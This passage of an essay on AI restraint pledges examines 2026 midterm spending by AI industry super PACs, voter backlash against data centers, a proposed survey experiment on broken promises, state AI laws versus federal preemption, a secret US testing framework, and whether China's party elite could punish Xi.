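| The two AI networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | $250 million | White |

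Party campaigns and their allies spent far more on ads about data centers than the AI networks spent in total. On the eve of the vote, Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject of AI.

The networks' candidates did badly in close races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a *Fortune* tally cited by Stan. Public First's candidates fared poorly alongside Leading the Future's, which fits a national swing against Republicans better than a judgment by voters on AI safety. Voters may not have known which network supported which candidate. White found that the AI and cryptocurrency committees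 had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, but she counted the two industries together.

The closest contest to a vote on AI safety was a Democratic primary in June for a New York congressional seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped defeat an advocate of regulation without getting an opponent of regulation nominated.

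Leading the Future campaigned to punish politicians for supporting restraint. If such campaigns work, they give leaders more political reason to break their pledges. This one does not seem to have worked very well. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in that election, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

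### Did looser AI rules cost votes?

Some results from the 2026 midterms suggest that voters did. *Newsweek* rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when *Newsweek* published *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 were boosters. Whether that reflects a pattern depends on how many House Republicans were boosters to begin with. If 80 percent were, one would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters by chance.

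Several candidates who campaigned for stricter rules also won. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and for a federal agency to regulate AI. But he tied AI to jobs and affordability, and Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, whether or not they had a position on AI.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written for Talking Points Memo by survey researchers from the University of Massachusetts, argued that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers were related. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their own communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. The CBS exit polls suggest that such opposition has a limited effect on votes. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having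 a new data center nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

Voters may instead have been thinking about bills, land and jobs. When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters in the local contests worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. A post-election Hart Research poll released by Climate Power found that voters in battleground districts blamed data centers more than anything else for making energy prices worse. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and chose what to publish, but the finding fits the other evidence. Nearly half of voters also saw their ballot as a rebuke of Trump, according to early results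 in Twin Cities News Talk's *Early Exit Polls Show Voters See Midterms As A Rebuke On Trump* (2026).

Campaigning against data centers did not reliably win votes either. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so nobody stood out by opposing them. These Democrats may also have done worse because they ran the ads in the districts that were hardest to win. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached but still lost.

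I think the second reading better explains what motivated most voters, though it may separate AI from electricity too sharply.

Data centers may be the one part of the AI industry that people can see and vote against. In the webinar that Mills covered, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily took voters' worries about electricity and water seriously, but argued that wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw data centers. Members of Cygnal's focus groups called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

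Voters' motives matter to a foreign government trying to predict American policy. Climate Power wants technology companies to pay for their own power and grid connections, use new clean energy, and give communities a say over projects. A government could meet all these demands and still build more data centers than before and drop every safety test. If voters mainly want lower bills, their anger will restrain AI development only until somebody finds a way to lower them.

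Voters who did care about safety could do little to punish weak safety rules by switching parties, because the two parties held similar positions. *Newsweek* found that Republican and Democratic lawmakers were close, on average, on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed widely only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on the five-point scale and Democrats 1.97.

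### Was anyone punished for a broken promise?

The best-known attacks on incumbents were about money. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as a puppet of the president who cared more about his data center than about living costs. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop consumers from paying for grid upgrades for data centers, but it failed, and he lost his seat.

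Some outside groups did campaign on AI policy itself. Curi reports that Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads against both Republicans and Democrats over their positions on AI, and that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' records. Those ads came closer to punishing politicians for lax rules, but none of these campaigns, as the press described them, accused an incumbent of breaking a commitment on AI safety.

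Incumbents had also made few AI pledges that they could break. When Trump repealed the 2023 executive order on AI, he was discarding Biden's commitment, not his own. The midterms therefore could not show whether voters punish broken AI pledges.

A better test may come from the states. The new governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised moratoriums on data center construction, according to Mansoor. Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa had called on Abbott to impose one in Texas until the legislature could pass restrictions. If one of these governors lets construction go ahead, voters will have a specific promise to hold against them. Even then, it would be hard to separate the penalty for the broken promise from the penalty for the construction. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored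 a temporary ban, so a governor of Ohio who allowed construction would be unpopular even without a promise. The governors would also face competition from other states, which may frighten voters less than competition from China does.

### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could separate the two penalties. Respondents would read about a president deciding whether to allow the release of a powerful AI model without safety tests. Researchers would randomly assign each of them one of three accounts:

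- The president never promised to require tests, and he allows the release.
- He promised to require tests, and he blocks the release until the company has done them.
- He promised to require tests, and he allows the release without them.

Half of the people in each group would also read that China had stopped testing its own models and was about to overtake the United States, making six versions in all. The president who made no promise has to allow the release too. Otherwise, any difference between his approval and the promise-breaker's would be partly due to their different policies.

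| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No promise and release, against broken promise and release | The audience cost |
| Kept promise, against broken promise | What the president gains or loses in approval by keeping his word |
| Either gap with the news about China, against the same gap without it | How far the excuse reduces the penalty |

The news about China excuses only a president who allows the release, and it gives voters a reason to think a president who keeps his promise is naive. If his approval fell below that of the president who broke the promise, restraint would have become a political liability just when a rival was advancing quickly. Researchers could directly measure how much approval a president loses for requiring tests by adding one who never promised anything but required them anyway.

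The experiment would need a large sample because the penalty may be small. If approval is near 50 percent, researchers need roughly 3.9/*d*² people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is about 270 people for a 12-point gap, like the one Levy and colleagues found for a broken promise to stay out of a war. A 5-point gap would require nearly 1,600 people per version, or about 9,400 across the six versions. Detecting whether the excuse changes the gap by 5 points would require twice as many. Levy and colleagues had about 370 people per version, enough to reliably detect a gap of around 10 points but not one of 5.

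Researchers should also vary the president's party, because Republicans and Democrats rate American leadership so differently. They could have scientists or opposition politicians dispute the claim about China in some versions. They should ask respondents how they would vote as well as whether they approve, since a president can lose approval over AI without losing many votes.

Patell and Guest were still unsure in 2026 how Americans would react to a broken AI promise, which suggests they knew of no experiment on the question.

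## How much do legislatures, courts and the press add?

Legislatures and courts can make an AI pledge harder to break, and opposition parties and the press can help expose a breach. So far, a pledge's legal form seems to have mattered more than publicity. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI with a signature, but a year of federal pressure has not removed California's law on the most powerful models. However, the surviving state laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, so they do little to slow AI development.

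### Statutes and courts

A leader can drop a spoken promise by never mentioning it again, but to drop a law he usually has to propose a repeal, find the votes and defend it in a debate that opponents and journalists can follow. The public is then more likely to find out, and other politicians get a chance to stop him whether or not voters care.

Losing such a vote is not strictly an audience cost, because it prevents the leader from reneging rather than punishing him for it. A rival government may not care whether an audience cost or a statute keeps the pledge in force, but an audience cost disappears when voters stop caring, while a statute fails when the leader has the votes to repeal it. Repealing a federal law in the United States normally takes majorities in both chambers of Congress, the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. A British government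 with a secure majority in the House of Commons can repeal most laws, so an identical statute would bind it less.

Governments can also weaken a law without repealing it by postponing its start, understaffing the regulator, or declining to enforce it. Courts can fine a company that breaks the law if the authorities sue, but they can do less when the authorities choose not to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. A government that stopped checking AI companies' test results could therefore renege on a statute without losing a vote or a court case.

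Judges have even less basis for enforcing promises without legal force. British courts do not enforce election manifestos, and American executive orders usually contain a clause that denies anyone the right to sue over them.

Courts can also obstruct restraint. An analysis of Trump's June 2026 order on AI, published by the law and policy site Just Security, argued that courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory permit system without plausible backing in statute. A president might sincerely promise a rival that he will hold back dangerous models, but a company could then sue and win. A pledge that rests on a law is safer from such lawsuits too.

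### Opposition parties and the press

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that opposition parties help democracies make believable threats. An opposition party wants to win office and often knows more about a dispute than voters do, so it has a motive to speak out against a threat it expects the government not to carry out. If it supports the threat instead, a foreign government has more reason to take the threat seriously. By the same logic, an opposition party should be eager to tell voters when the government has dropped a restraint pledge.

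An opposition party will attack the government for breaking an AI restraint pledge only if it expects voters to mind. The British Conservatives, who lost office in 2024, had preferred voluntary commitments and existing regulators to a new AI law, which left them poorly placed to attack Labour for failing to pass one. An opposition party that wants faster AI development may even attack the government for keeping its pledge.

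Slantchev doubts that an opposition party can create audience costs in a democracy. In his model, the leader and the opposition both know whether a policy is good, and citizens have to work it out from what politicians do and say. The opposition in a democracy can criticize freely and wants the leader's job, so citizens cannot tell an honest warning from electioneering and learn nothing from the criticism. In a harsh autocracy, the opposition endorses everything because the leader represses all dissent. The opposition's behavior can fully reveal whether the policy is good only in regimes between the two, where repression is neither too hard nor too easy for the leader.

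A free press can solve this problem because it does not compete for office. Even noisy and somewhat biased reports can give citizens enough information to make a leader careful. In one of Slantchev's illustrations, citizens begin with a bias of about 80 percent in the leader's favor, and when news is poor, he is certain to persist with a bad policy. Improving the quality of the news by less than 20 percent cuts the chance that he persists to 25 percent. If the news stayed poor, citizens' bias would have to shift against him by more than 45 percent to have the same effect. These numbers come from a model rather than from real elections, but they suggest that accurate reporting can matter more than a leader's unpopularity.

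The reporting has to include something people can verify. Slantchev cites the Pentagon Papers (the leaked official history of the Vietnam War) and the Iran-Contra affair (the secret arms sales that sharply reduced Ronald Reagan's popularity). An AI equivalent might be a leaked test report showing that officials had approved a model they knew was dangerous. Without such a document, voters would mostly hear a ministry and its critics disagree about a technical standard.

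His model also implies that audience costs are most likely when elections are close, the policy is important, and replacing the leader would change it a lot. American voters in 1968 cared intensely about Vietnam but could not tell Richard Nixon's position from Hubert Humphrey's. Voters may have similar difficulty with AI safety, because the two parties' lawmakers differ little on it.

Democracies also differ from one another. In *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, Baum and Potter (2013) argue that electoral rules affect the number of major parties, and that more parties mean more opponents who might expose a leader's failures. They argue that this works only if the public has good access to the mass media. In their statistical tests, leaders of countries with both more parties and good media access did better with their threats and with the conflicts they started.

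This would put the United States, with its two parties, at a disadvantage compared with much of Europe. But the tests covered military disputes, and a broken AI pledge is harder for an opposition politician to explain than a failed threat. Having more parties might still help in another way, because it is more likely that at least one wants AI restraint and will complain when the government abandons it.

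### What happened to the AI pledges

Since 2023, democratic governments have made AI commitments in several legal forms. Colorado's law mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems, and most of the other commitments require testing or disclosure rather than a slowdown, so not all of them are restraint pledges in the full sense.

| Commitment | Legal form | What happened | Price of retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
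| US safety order, October 2023 | Executive order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | None apparent |
| Labour's promise of binding rules, 2024 | Party manifesto | Ministers were still delaying a bill in August 2025 | None apparent |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU regulation | The Commission moved to postpone the rules for high-risk uses | New legislation |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | State statute | The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 | New legislation |
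| California's SB 53, 2025 | State statute | In force, and the governor has proposed strengthening it | No retreat |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | State statute | Enacted after the governor negotiated changes | No retreat since |
| US testing framework, 2026 | Executive order and an unpublished document | The administration is withholding the text | Nobody outside can tell whether there was one |

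The American order of 2023 was the easiest to undo, because Biden signed it without a vote in Congress and Trump could revoke it the same way, which he did less than fifteen months later. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", used existing law to make companies report on their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a public threshold. It also aimed to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

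The British promise had even less legal force. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that a year after Labour won, the government was still delaying AI legislation, though it had published a plan for AI's economic opportunities. By convention the House of Lords does not block a bill that the winning party promised in its manifesto, so the pledge would have made a law easier to pass, but no institution could force ministers to introduce one.

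Delay is also harder to punish than repeal, because the government doesn't break its word on any particular day. Labour does not have to face a general election until 2029, and until then ministers can answer any complaint by saying a bill is on its way. A promise to introduce the bill within a year would have given journalists a deadline to report on.

Britain also retreated by changing an institution's job. Kraus describes how the country's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The institute continued to test AI models for other dangers, and a voter would have had to compare two sets of official documents to notice what had been dropped.

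Retreat was harder in the European Union, where the AI Act is binding law. Its obligations for general-purpose models, the category that includes the most powerful systems, began to apply in August 2025, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, some of them to as late as December 2027, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments also had to agree to any change.

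The Commission therefore had to make its case in public and negotiate, which is the kind of burden a statute imposes. But the Act had no single author whom voters could blame, because the Commission drafted it, the Parliament amended it, and ministers from 27 countries approved it. France first proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models. According to Kraus, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules 18 months later, after the French AI company Mistral had appeared. Few French voters are likely to have followed either position.

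The postponement also did not change the obligations for general-purpose models, which matter most here. A rival worried about a dangerous lead in AI would care much more about those obligations and has little reason to care when Europe starts to regulate software that screens job applicants. In 2025 the Commission did withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but that was easier because the directive had never become law.

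### California against Washington

States have passed the US laws that come closest to a binding restraint pledge. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the bills that followed and found that several states had moved toward transparency and away from making companies liable for harm. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, California adopted one of these bills, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act on December 19. Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's law only after the legislature agreed to amend it.

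California's and New York's laws both require developers to publish their plans for managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and to report safety incidents to state officials. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York's law follows California's closely rather than adding conflicting rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since joined them.

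Republicans in Washington tried to stop such laws before they passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The vote shows how a legislature can protect a rule that it did not write and that some of its members probably dislike. It is not evidence that 99 senators wanted AI restraint, since many objected to a loss of state power or of protections for children and artists.

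Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, he signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which aimed for a single national policy on AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission had the power to erase state law.

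By late November 2026, no federal statute had done so either. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Its two sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover much of what California and New York already require. But on November 19 Trahan called for the bill to set a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. A Democratic House will take up the question in January 2027.

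Trump ended Biden's AI order on his first day in office, but California's SB 53 was still law after a year of lawsuits, funding threats and draft bills. Much of the law's protection from reversal comes from federalism, because California's legislature answers to different voters than the president does. A unitary state such as Britain could not offer a rival the same protection.

A legislature can still rewrite a statute under pressure, as Colorado's did with its 2024 AI Act. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled on the lawsuits. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis already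 supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

Polis is also the clearest case of a leader retreating from a law that he had signed himself. Voters could hold the broken promise against him, but he could not run for a third consecutive term, so they had few ways to punish him. State legislators who supported the change did face re-election, but they had a better defense than most because they could say they had replaced the law rather than abandoned it.

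State laws are an imperfect substitute for a national pledge. California can make a company publish its safety plan, but it cannot promise China anything on behalf of the United States or control what federal agencies build in secret. The publication requirement also does not oblige a company to stop training a model. SB 53 probably survived partly because it requires so little; the governor vetoed the bill that would have made developers liable for disasters.

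### When the next leader never made the promise

Leaders face audience costs when they break their own promises. A successor who never made the pledge loses support only if voters dislike the policy change itself. If voters welcome the change because they fear a foreign rival, the successor loses no support, and the old pledge does not constrain him.

A successor who campaigned against the pledge breaks his own promise if he keeps it, so the audience cost now works against restraint. Trump was in this position in January 2025. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that he had campaigned on repealing what his party's platform called Biden's dangerous executive order. Revoking it let him tell supporters that he had kept his word. Biden had made the commitment but was out of office, and voters could not punish him for what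 Trump did.

The repeal is poor evidence about whether audience costs exist, because it would have happened in the same way even if voters punished every broken promise severely.

Some of the penalty could pass to a successor. In the experiment on promises to stay out of a war, many respondents worried that other countries would doubt future American promises, and they might worry about this whoever was president. But every president in that experiment's story broke his own promise. Researchers could test whether voters care about the country's word as well as the leader's by adding a version in which a new president drops an inherited pledge.

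Elections and term limits restrict how long even a popular pledge can depend on the leader who made it. An American president can win only two terms, so if a slowdown has to last ten years, someone else will almost certainly be in office before it ends. A president who has won his last election may also lose interest in keeping the pledge. A prime minister has no fixed limit but can lose office at any time.

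Newsom's latest proposal has this weakness. On November 18, 2026, he called for California to have emergency power to shut down AI systems, along with baseline safety standards, compulsory oversight by outside experts and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable versions of themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). These measures would restrain developers far more than SB 53 does. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he will face no audience costs in California if the next governor ignores the proposal. The next governor will have made no such promise unless he or she adopts it.

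A party's pledge can outlast a leader's. Labour made its AI promise in a manifesto, so a new Labour prime minister would still face voters as leader of the party that made it. A commitment shared by both main parties would be stronger, because neither could win office by promising to scrap it. Democrats and Republicans are close enough on AI safety to make this conceivable, and the FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party. But if both parties later decided that China was getting too far ahead, they could drop the commitment together, and voters who wanted to keep it would have neither main party to vote for.

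Legislation deals with succession most directly, because it stays in force even if a new leader doesn't feel bound by a predecessor's promise. To repeal it, the successor needs votes in the legislature as well as a mandate from voters. Had Congress written Biden's reporting rules into a statute, Trump could still have promised to repeal them, but he would have needed votes from senators in the other party. He could also have stopped enforcing them, which again raises the problem of finding out what the government is doing.

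### The framework nobody can read

The Trump administration later made its own safety commitment. On June 2, 2026, the president signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the Federal Register published three days later. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. The companies and the government would jointly choose which partners got early access.

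The National Security Agency's director decides which models the framework covers. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" once it passes a secret threshold on a classified test of hacking ability. The order creates no licensing requirement and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government*, a policy newsletter, had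 described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

An administration that had promised to get out of the industry's way ended up delaying the release of powerful models. This was a form of restraint, and a foreign government could see some of it because OpenAI told its customers why they had to wait. But a few delayed launches in June and July do not amount to a pledge about what officials will do next time.

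The White House said it had finished the framework by August 1. Two days later, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to an article republished by AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, which included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would learn the details. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

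The institutions that should expose a broken promise did seek information about the framework. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to demand answers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. On September 1, the nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

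The administration then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the October 30 letter in which officials withheld 30 records, totaling 60 pages, in full. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. Voters had not seen any of the records when they voted in the midterms four days after the letter.

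Suppose that in 2027 the administration quietly lets a company release a model that failed the government's tests. To call this a broken promise, a voter would need to know that the framework covered the model, that the model had failed, and that the government had promised to hold back models that failed. The first depends on a classified threshold, the second on a confidential test, and the third on a document that the administration will not publish. A journalist could get all three from a leak. An opposition politician who guessed at them would sound like any other critic of the president, so voters could not tell whether the accusation was signal or noise, in Slantchev's terms.

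Under Biden's order, by contrast, anyone could read the computing threshold and the list of what companies had to report. The reports were confidential, so the government could still have ignored a bad result in secret. But it could not have raised the threshold or dropped the reporting requirement without people noticing, and when Trump revoked the order, people could see which requirements he had ended.

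Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A detailed list of hacking tests could help criminals, or help a company train its model to pass them. National security also gives democratic governments a familiar reason to control what the public learns, as the British Ministry of Defence did during the Falklands War. Secrecy may also suit leaders who want to keep their options open, because the public can't punish a government for breaking a promise it kept secret.

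Officials could publish much more without revealing the tests. They could state whether companies must wait for a decision, how many models the government has reviewed, and how many it has asked companies to delay. Voters and foreign governments would still not know how well the reviews worked, but they could notice if the reviews stopped.

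## Can the Communist Party elite punish a leader who breaks a pledge?

In some one-party states, foreign governments seem to take a leader's threats as seriously as those of a democratic leader, perhaps because his colleagues could remove him. China under Xi Jinping is probably no longer such a state, because Xi dominates the army, the party's investigators and senior appointments. Even officials who could punish him might not want to punish him for abandoning AI restraint, since many have more to gain from faster development.

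### How insiders remove a leader

In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) compares removing a leader to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Similarly, two politburo members may both want a new leader, but neither wants to be the only one to move against the current one.

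In an autocracy, a leader who learns who is complaining can punish them, so party insiders hide their views instead of telling each other what they want and then acting. A politburo may applaud a leader most of its members want removed. Their chance of discovering that they agree depends largely on who controls the security services. A leader who commands the secret police himself will probably hear of a plot early, but he may not if the police answer to a collective body.

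Control over appointments affects what happens to insiders once the leader is gone. Officials who rose through the party can expect to keep their careers under someone else, but those who owe their positions to the leader may prefer a bad leader to a new one. For example, Saddam Hussein filled top offices with relatives and loyal associates, and the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity.

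A hypothetical example shows how these dangers combine. Suppose an official would gain 10 units from a successful plot, which needs ten colleagues and succeeds if none informs on him. In a mild regime, a failed plot costs him his job, a loss of 10 units, so he will try if the chance of success is above 50 percent. If each colleague has a 5 percent chance of informing, the plot succeeds 60 percent of the time, and he goes ahead. In a harsh regime, he may be shot, a loss of 190 units, so he needs a 95 percent chance of success. If each colleague has a 20 percent chance of informing, the plot succeeds only 11 percent of the time, so he keeps quiet even if all ten colleagues agree with him.

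The Soviet Union moved roughly from the harsh case to the mild one within a few years. Stalin controlled the secret police and could fire, imprison or kill officials as he liked. After he died in 1953, the party limited the KGB's power to try and sentence people, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had no police force of his own. Most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to oust Khrushchev in 1957, but the Central Committee kept him in office. In 1964 his opponents waited until they were sure that the KGB, majorities in both bodies and party officials around the country supported them. They removed Khrushchev, and nearly all the other top officials kept their positions.

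Khrushchev's removal is weaker evidence that insiders punish leaders for breaking their word. He had withdrawn Soviet missiles from Cuba two years earlier, but his colleagues also blamed him for farming failures and constant reorganizations of the party. Insiders are even less likely to overthrow a leader just for waiving an AI safety test, though a broken pledge could add to their complaints. Weeks notes that a leader who angers insiders may also have to spend more to keep them loyal, so their anger can hurt him even if he stays in office.

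### The test on military disputes

Leaders tend to avoid situations in which they would be punished, so Weeks looked at how foreign governments responded to threats. Governments that believe a leader would suffer at home for backing down should be less likely to resist his threats.

Weeks used a standard record of military disputes, meaning cases in which one state threatened or used force against another. Her sample had 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999, and the outcome was whether the target responded with military action. She took most of her regime categories from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who classified dictatorships by asking, for example, whether the leader personally controlled the security apparatus and whether high office depended on his favor. Party control over access to high office counted toward classifying a regime as single-party. Geddes classified some regimes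 as hybrids, and Weeks grouped the partly personalist ones with the personalist regimes.

The table shows her estimates for a dispute over another state's policy, with the other factors she controlled for, such as military power, distance and alliances, set at typical values.

| Regime that started the dispute | Chance that the target responded militarily |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
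| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Earlier studies found that democracies met less resistance than autocracies, but they treated all autocracies alike. When Weeks separated them, single-party regimes met as little resistance as democracies, and personalist regimes met much more. The results held when she left out countries with many disputes, including China and the Soviet Union. Personalist regimes had an average score similar to that of most other autocracies on a common scale of democracy, so they were not simply the least democratic ones. The scores also did not explain which autocracies met resistance.

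Targets might also have resisted personalist leaders because a dictator who needs his army at home to prevent a coup may be reluctant to send it abroad. A foreign government could then doubt his threats even if his colleagues were able to remove him. Weeks considers this unlikely, partly because such leaders have less reason to worry about casualties. But Weeks infers audience costs from the behavior of foreign governments, which may have acted for several reasons.

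### Later challenges and measures

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser criticized this kind of data in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) because it includes many disputes in which nobody made a threat and does not properly measure whether threats worked. Suppose a government threatens to bomb its neighbor unless the neighbor hands over an island. The neighbor ignores the threat, and nothing happens. The threat has failed, but the data would suggest that the neighbor believed the threat, because it took no military action.

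Downes and Sechser built their own dataset of threats meant to make another state do something, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. Their finding is consistent with Weeks's view that democracies have no clear advantage. But it also weakens her evidence that single-party regimes have audience costs, because her test used the same kind of disputes and the same outcome as the earlier studies they challenged. Democracies and single-party regimes may also look equally credible because audience costs matter little in either.

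In *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* (2012), Uzonyi, Souva and Golder tried a more direct measure of the capacity to punish leaders, based on whether alternative rulers are available and how hard it is to mobilize against the current one. Both factors are useful for judging China. A leader without an obvious successor is safer because his opponents have to agree on a replacement as well as on removing him.

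Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* partly supports Weeks. It estimates audience costs for individual countries from monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007, without assuming that democracies have higher ones. Personalist regimes had lower audience costs than democracies, as Weeks had predicted. But democracies had higher audience costs than autocracies on average, even though some autocracies had very high ones.

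China belonged to a group of autocracies with legal provisions for removing the chief executive. Their average audience cost was 12 units on the model's scale, compared with 8 for autocracies without such provisions. The United States belonged to a group of more democratic countries with a foreign rival, which averaged 14. Similar countries that directly elected their leader and had no rival averaged 17, which suggests that the public gives leaders more freedom when the country has a rival.

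The gap between 12 and 14 is small, but these are averages for groups of countries before Xi took power. A legal provision can also remain in place after nobody dares to use it. China's constitution still lets the National People's Congress, its legislature, remove the president, so China would probably be in the same group today however much power Xi has gained.

In *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020), Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders argue that institutions give every government a default level of constraint, usually higher in democracies, which leaders can then tighten or loosen. An autocrat can sometimes make himself as vulnerable to punishment as a democratic leader is, and a democratic leader can sometimes escape punishment, but the ease and risk of doing so differ between them.

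Xi could give the Central Committee a formal vote on any change to an AI pledge, which might make the pledge more credible to a foreign government. But officials who had learned to oppose him on AI could then oppose him on Taiwan or the succession. The vote would also not add credibility if he could cancel it as easily as he had granted it, whereas an American president cannot cancel a statute alone.

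### Which kind of regime is China now?

Chinese insiders have removed leaders before. Deng Xiaoping and his allies had eased out Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, by 1981. Deng and other party elders, who had more power than the general secretary, then forced Hu Yaobang out of that post in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. No group of elders has that kind of power over Xi.

Weeks's data end in 1999, when China's top leaders were moving toward regular retirement. Jiang Zemin handed over the party leadership in 2002, and Hu Jintao did the same in 2012. In March 2018, the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's two-term limit. This gave Xi little new legal power, because his more important posts, as head of the party and of its Central Military Commission, had no such limit. But officials could no longer expect him to leave by a fixed date, and ambitious ones had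 less reason to gather support as possible successors.

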